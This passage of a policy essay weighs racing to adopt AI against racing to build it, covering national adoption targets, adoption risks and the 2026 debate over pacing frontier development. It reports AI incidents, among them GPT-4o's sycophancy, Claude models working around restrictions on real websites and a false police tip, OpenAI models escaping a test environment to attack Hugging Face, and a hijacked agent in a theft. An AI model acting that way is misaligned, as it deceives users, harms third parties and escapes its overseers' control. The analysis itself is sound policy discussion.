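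Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that such delays differ between technologies because military innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required relatively little reorganisation, so wealth largely determined which countries could have them. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their fleets around them, and most navies never tried to adopt them.

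His theory helps to explain why leads in cyber operations are short. An attack that needs only a small team and about $1,000 of computing is easy to adopt, so the capability spreads as soon as the model does. Using AI for command and targeting requires armed forces to change how officers make decisions. A country that manages this has an advantage that rivals can't copy just by obtaining the model.

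In a 2018 article, Horowitz suggested that if military algorithms stay close to civilian ones, AI could spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between the United States and China. He also allowed that the cost of computing might keep the best systems in a few countries. Ding and Dafoe disagree. They argue that an army can buy a dynamo without being able to use electricity widely, and that the military with the stronger civilian industry behind it will gain the advantage. Their evidence is the battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read the Russians' marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's military had tried hard to promote electrical engineering, but the country had too few companies and engineers to support it.

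To check that Russia wasn't simply backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe compared its use of electricity with its submarines, a narrow technology with few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, for which a limited number of skilled people was enough. Before the war it had 18 diesel-electric submarines, some as good as any in the world, and they fought effectively in the Black Sea.

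That comparison is meant to show what is special about electricity, but it also shows a limit of the diffusion view. Offensive hacking in 2026 resembles the submarine more than the dynamo, because a few skilled people with a good model can do great damage without a productive economy behind them. If Ding is right that China has a diffusion deficit, that may slow its growth and the modernisation of its army, but it would do little to protect an American hospital or power company from a Chinese team trying to enter its network. Russia's submarines depended on German engines, which became a serious problem once the two countries were at war. Chinese developers face a milder version of this problem, since the chips they most want are American.

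## The race to adopt AI and its safety risks

A government that accepts the diffusion view may race to adopt AI instead of racing to build it. If power comes from using AI across the economy, the country that adopts it fastest should gain most, and every year that a country's hospitals and factories go without AI looks like a year lost to a rival. The pressure to race would then fall on everyone who uses AI as well as on the few companies that build it. Klaassen and McDonald, who want the West to win at deployment, already argue roughly this way, and since 2025 governments have been setting goals and deadlines for adoption.

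### Adoption targets in China, America and Europe

China has the most explicit targets. The main policy document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), released that August. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and expects China to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so adoption will rise as people replace their old ones, whether or not anyone's work changes.

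Local governments have set more ambitious targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government, which runs a south-western municipality of more than 30 million people, promised in its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), to pass 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. Ministries have added plans for single industries. The manufacturing plan provides for 1,000 benchmark companies, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) describes a plan for software with goals for 2028.

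The planning agency in charge already reports more than 80% AI penetration in key industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), which also reports over 30 national bases where companies can try out applications. That figure may only mean that most firms use AI somewhere. About 70% of firms in the Western survey by Yotzov and colleagues also used AI, but most of their executives saw no effect on productivity.

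Some Chinese adoption goes deeper. ZTE, a telecommunications company, runs more than 80 AI agents at its Nanjing factory to decide which box goes to which point on the production line. The company told Xinhua that the distance covered each month to collect materials had fallen from over 400,000 metres to about 160,000 (*AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms*, 2026). This is the company's own account of one site, but it describes the kind of reorganisation that Ding means by diffusion.

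The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a race for "global dominance", but it also says that the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. It proposes a "try-first" culture and sandboxes in which companies can test AI quickly if they share the results. It also calls for regular assessments of how American security agencies compare with rivals in adopting AI, though it sets no percentage target for adoption across the economy. It tells agencies to find and revise rules that unnecessarily hinder AI's development or use.

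Washington also wants other countries to adopt American AI. Groups of companies had from April to June 2026 to propose export packages covering everything from chips to finished applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 proposals. That was three times what officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), in which the Commerce official David Fogel calls the contest "a race America has to win".

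In November the department picked the first 33 groups. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments, and that the sellers will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.) But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

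Europe is hurrying to catch up with the US and China in AI. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, had planned to report in March but presented a first blueprint on 30 November because AI was advancing so quickly. He says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that he picked six priority sectors, including health, transport and defence, and wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. The economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had proposed the same share in September, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that innovations must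 reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months". So far the Commission has promised only to review the recommendations.

### A race without a finish line

A country should lose much less by coming second in adopting AI than by coming second in building superintelligence. One country's gains from adoption mostly don't come at another's expense, since foreign customers also benefit when a Chinese factory becomes cheaper to run. A late adopter starts with cheaper models and can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes. In terms of the race models, the value of winning is small and arrives gradually, which ought to make everyone more careful.

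Selling AI abroad is more of a contest, because a ministry that has built its tax system on one supplier's model won't quickly rebuild it on another's. The student essay from Georgetown Law applies Ding's argument to this contest. It argues that the country whose systems are built into other countries' supply chains, public institutions and armed forces will shape the global order, and that Washington should therefore finance data centres abroad. Ding's evidence is about how well a country uses a technology, and there is little in it about what a country gains when foreigners use its version.

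Customers may also be freer to leave than the essay assumes. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) reports that developers have built over 150,000 variants of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. But the Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model based on Qwen, used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's small models need less computing power, fit on phones and can be trained on speech as well as text. Munga thinks such developers choose what suits them rather than taking China's side.

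Failures spread more widely in a race to adopt AI than in a race to develop it. A dangerous experiment at the frontier takes place in one of a few companies, which employ specialists to watch for trouble. Adoption puts AI into huge numbers of clinics, banks and council offices that have no such specialists. Most of their failures will be much smaller than a catastrophe at the frontier and easier to undo, but there will be many more of them. A rush to adopt adds to the number of users and makes each one more prone to accidents. If a campaign doubles the number of adopters and haste raises each one's accident rate by 50%, accidents triple (2 × 1.5). Adoption is also harder to stop. A few laboratories could agree to stop training a model, but nobody could get a million firms to switch off a tool that they had rebuilt their work around.

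### How hurry adds risk

The most obvious danger is that organisations use a system before they have tested it properly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI could restore the old version for all of them at once. Organisations that adopt AI can't reverse the decisions they have already made in the same way.

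Australia's government made a mistake of that harder kind with "Robodebt", a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. From 2016, staff no longer checked suspicious cases with employers, and the government relied on a formula that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The formula was simple arithmetic, not AI, so even a complete halt to frontier AI development wouldn't have protected anybody from it.

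Testing the system isn't enough if its users trust it too much. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 business consultants realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI worked faster and better. On a task the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, and a short briefing on how to use the tool didn't help. Newer models would probably get that task right, but they still fail at others, and their users have even less reason to expect those failures.

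Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes because of it. People would over-rely on AI at any speed of adoption, but adoption targets make the problem worse because employees who check every answer count as slower adopters than those who accept every answer unchecked.

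Mistakes also do more harm when many institutions make the same ones at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use diagnostic tools, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the tools fail independently, about ten hospitals have a failure each year and can send their patients to the others. If all 1,000 use the same tool, most years have no failures, but each year there's a 1% chance that every hospital has one at the same time and patients have nowhere else to go. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

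Buying AI models from different suppliers reduces the risk of simultaneous failures less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Ordinary software has already caused simultaneous failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

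A government can also cause the shared failure on purpose. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) treats faster adoption as one of several strategies for countries without a frontier model. The best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If AI improves quickly and the lead is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, and a country that has hurried to adopt needs some other leverage over its supplier.

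AI agents add a different danger because they act as well as answer. An agent that books travel or moves money needs passwords and permissions, and anyone who takes control of it can use them. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, which belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal said that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is good evidence that a company's own AI gives attackers another way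 in. It is weaker evidence about the risks of rushing to adopt AI, since careful companies also give their tools access to valuable things.

An AI agent can go beyond its instructions without being hijacked. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) and a similar report in Fortune.

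Anthropic called the impact minimal, and that seems fair on the evidence it has published. Two details matter more for an adoption race. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model from 2025, so slowing frontier development in 2026 would not have prevented the false tip. If a company that studies its own models took two months to find and report it, a hospital or a haulage firm would probably take longer. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A firm whose orders pass through agents would find it much harder to suspend their access.

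The last danger can arise without an accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't work without human participation. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. If AI does more of the work, people lose this leverage, even if every system does what its owner asks. Each step may be sensible by itself, since a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that protects its citizens' role falls behind one that collects more revenue from machines. Losing influence in one area also makes losses in others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws.

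This argument is theoretical, and Kulveit and his co-authors present it that way. Critics can reply that people who own shares or vote would keep some power without working, and that humans could use AI to defend their interests. But this danger fits the adoption race better than the others do, because competition to adopt AI drives it. A target of 90% adoption of AI agents encourages people to hand decisions to AI regardless of which ones they ought to keep.

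Some early evidence suggests that adopting AI can make it harder to go back to working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. If the AI did contribute, the clinics became less able to work without it within a few months, though nobody had decided that they should.

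### When safety speeds adoption

Adopting AI quickly seems to trade safety for speed, but some people deny this because accidents and distrust can stop a technology from spreading. The White House accepts part of this argument, although it dislikes AI regulation. Its officials listed distrust, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards for managing risks as reasons why sectors such as health care adopt AI slowly. Snabe's blueprint likewise includes certification of AI models and simpler rules among the things that would speed up adoption.

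The British airliner Comet is a good historical example. It became the first jet in commercial service in May 1952, years ahead of any American rival. In early 1954 two of them broke up in flight, and Britain withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a tank of water until it split, and traced the failure to metal fatigue. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, but an earlier test at higher pressure had strengthened that section and made the result misleading. An improved Comet returned in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's 707 entered service with Pan Am. Airlines bought more than 800 of the 707s, while only a little over 100 Comets were built in total. De Havilland's competitors learned from the investigation without having had the crashes themselves.

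Race pressure played a clearer part in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. A US House committee's 2020 investigation concluded that competition with Airbus had put pressure on Boeing's schedule and costs, and that the company had concealed important information about a new flight-control system. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

Robotaxis are the best example from AI itself. In August 2023 California let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December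 2024. Waymo kept operating and expanded to other cities, so the regulator's response penalised the company it held responsible without stopping the technology.

Accidents don't always slow adoption, though.

| Technology | What went wrong | What happened to adoption | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner | Two broke up in flight in early 1954 | Stopped for over four years | Propeller aircraft, then American jets |
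| Nuclear power in Japan | Meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 | Every reactor idle by May 2012 | Imported gas, oil and coal |
| Cruise robotaxis | A car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | Stopped, while a rival carried on | Waymo or a human driver |
| American steamboats | Boiler explosions killed thousands in the 19th century | Continued to grow | Little, before the railways |
| American cars | More than 50,000 deaths a year around 1970 | Continued to grow | Little, in most places |

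Steamboats and cars killed far more people than the Comet did, but people kept using them because they valued them highly and had few alternatives. Congress passed boiler inspection laws, but the stronger one came in 1852, decades after steamboats had become common. People gave up a dangerous technology when something else could take its place and a few regulators or companies could make the decision. For now, many uses of AI could be replaced, because people remember how they worked without it. If skills decline, as they may have in the Polish clinics, fewer uses will be replaceable.

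People who think safety helps adoption often cite nuclear power, as Ding has, but the example is ambiguous. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and costs were rising. The rules that followed the accident raised costs further. Someone who wanted more nuclear power could therefore blame either too little safety before 1979 or too much regulation afterwards.

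Stopping the use of a technology can also be more dangerous than continuing it. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that electricity prices rose so much after Japan shut its reactors that people heated their homes less, and that more people died from the cold than from the Fukushima nuclear accident. Preventing accidents therefore also avoids the harm caused by overreacting to them.

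Surveys offer less support than people claim for the idea that trust drives adoption. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, which tend to have stronger regulators. Distrust also hasn't kept people from using AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and spread. Distrust may matter more for a hospital board that has to approve a system than for someone who wants help with an email, but the surveys don't test that.

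Voters can block AI even if they use it. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes could slow both frontier development and adoption, since both need computing power. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Longer testing of a model would address none of these complaints. The votes support the broader claim that people harmed by a technology can stop it, but the remedy in this case would be cheaper power or cleaner sites.

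### When caution pays for itself

Whether hurry or care gets a country to wide adoption sooner depends on a few quantities. Suppose that testing delays a system by *T* months, that an accident would halt its use for *H* months, and that testing lowers the probability of such an accident from *p* to *q*. If the system brings the same gain every month, testing speeds up adoption overall when

*T* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

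If testing delays deployment by six months and an accident would halt use for 20 months, as with the 737 MAX, testing has to cut the probability of an accident by 30 percentage points to save as much time, on average, as it takes. The required reduction falls to 11 points if the halt lasts about 54 months, as with the Comet, and to five points if it lasts ten years. The formula leaves out the people the accident would hurt, so testing may well be worthwhile even when it reduces the risk by less. These thresholds apply only to the narrower claim that safety doesn't reduce speed.

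That claim is therefore most plausible for systems whose failures would be dramatic and hard to forgive, such as AI that flies aircraft, runs power grids or makes medical decisions by itself. It's least plausible for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a company spent six months testing a tool for summarising meetings, for example, it would only delay using the tool.

Testing may not benefit each firm even when it benefits the country. Suppose 100 firms are about to adopt similar agents, each firm has a 0.5% chance of an accident so bad that regulators halt all of them for five years, and a month of testing removes that risk. A firm that tests avoids at most 0.3 months of expected delay (0.005 × 60), which is less than the month it spends testing, so it won't test. If nobody tests, the chance of at least one accident is 39%, and every firm can expect to lose about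 24 months. All of them would be better off if testing were mandatory. Race models describe the same problem among laboratories, and adoption targets give firms even more reason to skip testing.

California's treatment of the robotaxi companies suggests a way to reduce these risks. If regulators can tell careful firms from careless ones and stop only the careless, each firm faces the consequences of its own accidents and has a reason to prevent them. Certification could make the same distinction before a system is sold, so that a hospital could buy one without having to judge the AI itself. Both approaches require competent government inspectors, and a government trying to meet an adoption deadline may be tempted to certify too easily.

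The formula gives no incentive to prevent failures that nobody notices. An accident that never makes the news doesn't halt adoption, so testing to prevent it doesn't speed adoption up, however much harm it avoids. Over-reliance, lost skills and the slow transfer of decisions to AI are mostly failures of this kind. For these harms, rushing does win the adoption race, so people who care about them can't rely on the argument that safety is good for business.

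Zhu Keli, an economist interviewed by Xinhua about AI Plus, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and warns against a rush in education, health care and public administration. The Chinese cabinet similarly asks for "safe, steady, and orderly" progress with AI in government. It also asks for systems that tolerate trial and error. That approach suits a warehouse better than a school, because ZTE's staff will know by the end of a shift if an agent has sent the wrong box, while a school that lets AI do too much of its pupils' thinking might not notice the harm for ten years.

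## What safety restraint costs a country

Safety restraint can mean a rule that makes a hospital test an AI tool before using it, which slows adoption, or a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, which slows progress at the frontier. Premise 6, the claim that restraint slows the frontier more than adoption, is true only of the second kind. The cost of restraint to a country therefore depends on which kind it chooses and on how fast AI is improving at the time.

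### What each kind of restraint slows

| Kind of restraint | What it slows | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing before release | The date on which users get each new model | Users who need the newest model |
| Limits on the speed of frontier development | The frontier | Leading AI companies |
| Limits on deployment | Adoption | Hospitals, schools, employers and start-ups |
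| Outside evaluators and incident reporting | Very little | AI companies, in money, staff time and secrecy |

If a company tested every model for three extra months before release, its users would get each model three months later. The delay wouldn't grow, because the company could train its next model during the testing. It would grow if the company also had to finish testing each model before using it to build the next one. A company that produces a new generation every six months would then take nine, and so progress at two thirds of its old speed. People who worry about recursive self-improvement want this stricter kind of testing, because the danger they fear begins inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank,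 notes that those models were unreleased, so longer testing before release would not have prevented the attacks.

Outside evaluation costs little compared with training a model. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that two non-profit groups that test models spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, while training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. If a company spent $25 million on similar tests, its training costs would rise by at most 0.1%. People at AI companies thought the figure was closer to 1% once delay and complexity were included, and the next round of rules might add another 1%. The same article equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that measure, a 2% rise in training costs would reduce a lead by three to six days.

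Small burdens can add up, though. Astral Codex Ten also considers a case where ten rules each raise costs by 10%. Together they would make training 2.6 times as expensive, which on the same scale means a loss of five to ten months, about the length of the whole American lead.

Limits on deployment fall on the institutions that use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions, such as a school or an employer, to assess every year whether the system might discriminate, notify everyone it could affect and let them appeal. AI companies can afford lawyers, but a small clinic may decide to do without AI. Banking offers a precedent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor who mostly favours regulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs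 by more than $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage and credit.

How long such rules delay adoption depends heavily on the regulator. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for permission to release its ERNIE Bot. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. America's drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms changed the process. Abiri takes this as evidence that safety and speed are compatible. It shows that a well-run regulator can save companies a lot of time, but both review times come from a regulated industry, so they don't measure how much sooner drugs would reach patients without any review.

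### A pause at the frontier and a delay in adoption

A country's output gain from AI is again the share of the economy that uses AI multiplied by the gain per user. In this example, AI raises its users' output by 10% at first, and better models add one percentage point a year, so the gain per user is 15% after five years. By then 30% of the economy uses AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Output is 4.5% higher than it would be without AI (0.30 × 0.15).

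If the country had paused frontier development for one year, its users would have last year's models, and the output gain would be 4.2% (0.30 × 0.14). If it had instead delayed adoption by a year, the gain would be 3.9% (0.26 × 0.15). The pause lowers the gain by 0.3 percentage points and the delay lowers it by 0.6, which is consistent with premise 6.

The result reverses if models improve much faster. In the second column below, the gain per user also starts at 10% but grows by half each year.

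| After five years | Gain per user rises one point a year | Gain per user grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per user | 15% | 76% |
| Output gain without restraint | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Cost of a one-year frontier pause | 0.3 points | 7.6 points |
| Cost of a one-year adoption delay | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |

With a frontier pause, the country loses a year's growth in the gain per user, and with an adoption delay it loses a year's growth in adoption. The loss is larger for whichever has been growing faster in percentage terms. In the example, adoption grew by about 15% in the last year, from 26% of the economy to 30%, so the country loses less from a frontier pause only while the gain per user grows by less than that. Premise 6 is therefore not enough to make restraint cheap, because a measure that slows only the frontier could still be very expensive.

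The evidence on which column is closer to reality is mixed. In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up across the industry. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, though the size of the increase depended on the method. All of these measure test performance, but the table depends on how much an ordinary user gains, which most firms in the Western survey couldn't yet detect. The first column is probably closer for most of the economy and the second for software and AI research.

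This makes it harder to use the diffusion view to defend a slowdown. Amodei thinks companies should slow down because AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026 and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A two-year pause would cost 0.6 points of output in the first column and 12.7 in the second. A slowdown would therefore lose more output if he is right about the speed and users feel it, which is also when he thinks it is most necessary. If he is wrong, it would lose little output, but there would be less reason for it.

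But he is proposing to pace the frontier, which is milder than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to it. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories of the employees' statement want AI to go at least as fast as their opponents expect it to go anyway. In the example, a speed limit might hold growth in the gain per user to 25% a year instead of 50%. Output would then be 9.2% higher after five years, which is 13.6 points less than on the unrestrained path but still twice the gain in the first column. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the unrestrained path was safe.

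Companies could also make up part of the loss by spreading the AI they already have. IFP proposes that when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move computing power and staff out of the riskiest work and into safety research, running existing models for customers, and building applications. In the slow case (first column), raising adoption from 30% to 32.1% of the economy would offset the loss from a year's pause. In the fast case (second column), adoption would have to rise to 45%. Shifting resources to diffusion could plausibly offset a pause in the slow case, but hardly in the fast one. It would also work only if a shortage of computing power is part of what holds adoption back, and for many firms the obstacles are habits and regulations.

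### The pacing debate of 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the idea of a slowdown. In a memo that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

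On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September. The statement asks only for the ability to slow down, though it has often been read as a call to do so, and building that ability reduces a country's output and lead by almost nothing. The day after the statement was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), though no company seemed able to slow down alone.

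OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model until then, in early September. That suggests a company can partly pause without losing its place in the race, but Astra may have been nearly finished when the pause began. Pachocki wrote a few days later that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

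Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that same month. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and that today's models are a rich source of such lessons. The Hugging Face attack alarmed him because he expects that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

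1. Outside evaluators with employee-like access check each company's safety practices, including how it trains its models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

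The first step in Amodei's plan is the least burdensome kind of restraint, and only the second and third would slow frontier AI development. None of the steps limits what a hospital or factory may do with models it already has, so the plan fits premise 6 well.

It was much less clear how anyone would carry out the later steps. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment point out that the industry had no agreed standard for "paced" development. The standard could be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on computing power, or a rule on how companies divide their resources between serving current models and developing new ones. The last would come closest to IFP's idea, because companies could use the resources they couldn't put into development to serve customers. Leicht adds that the government would have to remove legal barriers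 to coordination, and that President Trump might instead use antitrust law to stop it.

The Trump administration opposed a slowdown. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had already said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Leicht, Trump also indicated that he wasn't interested. China's foreign ministry rejected the idea too and called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's response reflects the rivalry between the two countries and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

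### An accord and a hotline

Two agreements followed within a week of each other, and neither slows anything.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next round due by November. The White House and Chinese statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". Before the summit, economic officials had talked in New York about giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged both governments to start discussing in their September talks how to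 moderate the speed of AI development. Bessent led the American side, and the published statements don't mention speed.

A hotline of this kind could still be very useful. If an AI system built in one country started attacking networks in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. The hotline doesn't reduce either country's output or lead, which is probably one reason they could agree on it.

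Four days after the visit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

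The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said only that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. All four layers fall in the cheapest row of the table of restraints. Companies that honour them will spend money and management time, and could discover problems that make them slow down, but no layer by itself sets a speed or delays a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

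In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation built on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more broadly. The first three principles overlap with the accord, but a law would also bind companies that didn't volunteer. The last two would set a country back somewhat at the frontier, and neither the accord nor the summit addressed them.

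### Arguments from the lead and from diffusion

Nearly everyone in this debate, including those who wanted to slow down, focused on who leads in frontier AI. Bessent made the strongest claim when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei shares much of this view. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China. In its paper on the contest with China, Anthropic says democracies should lead in both development and deployment, but it calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and discusses how to protect the lead in compute.

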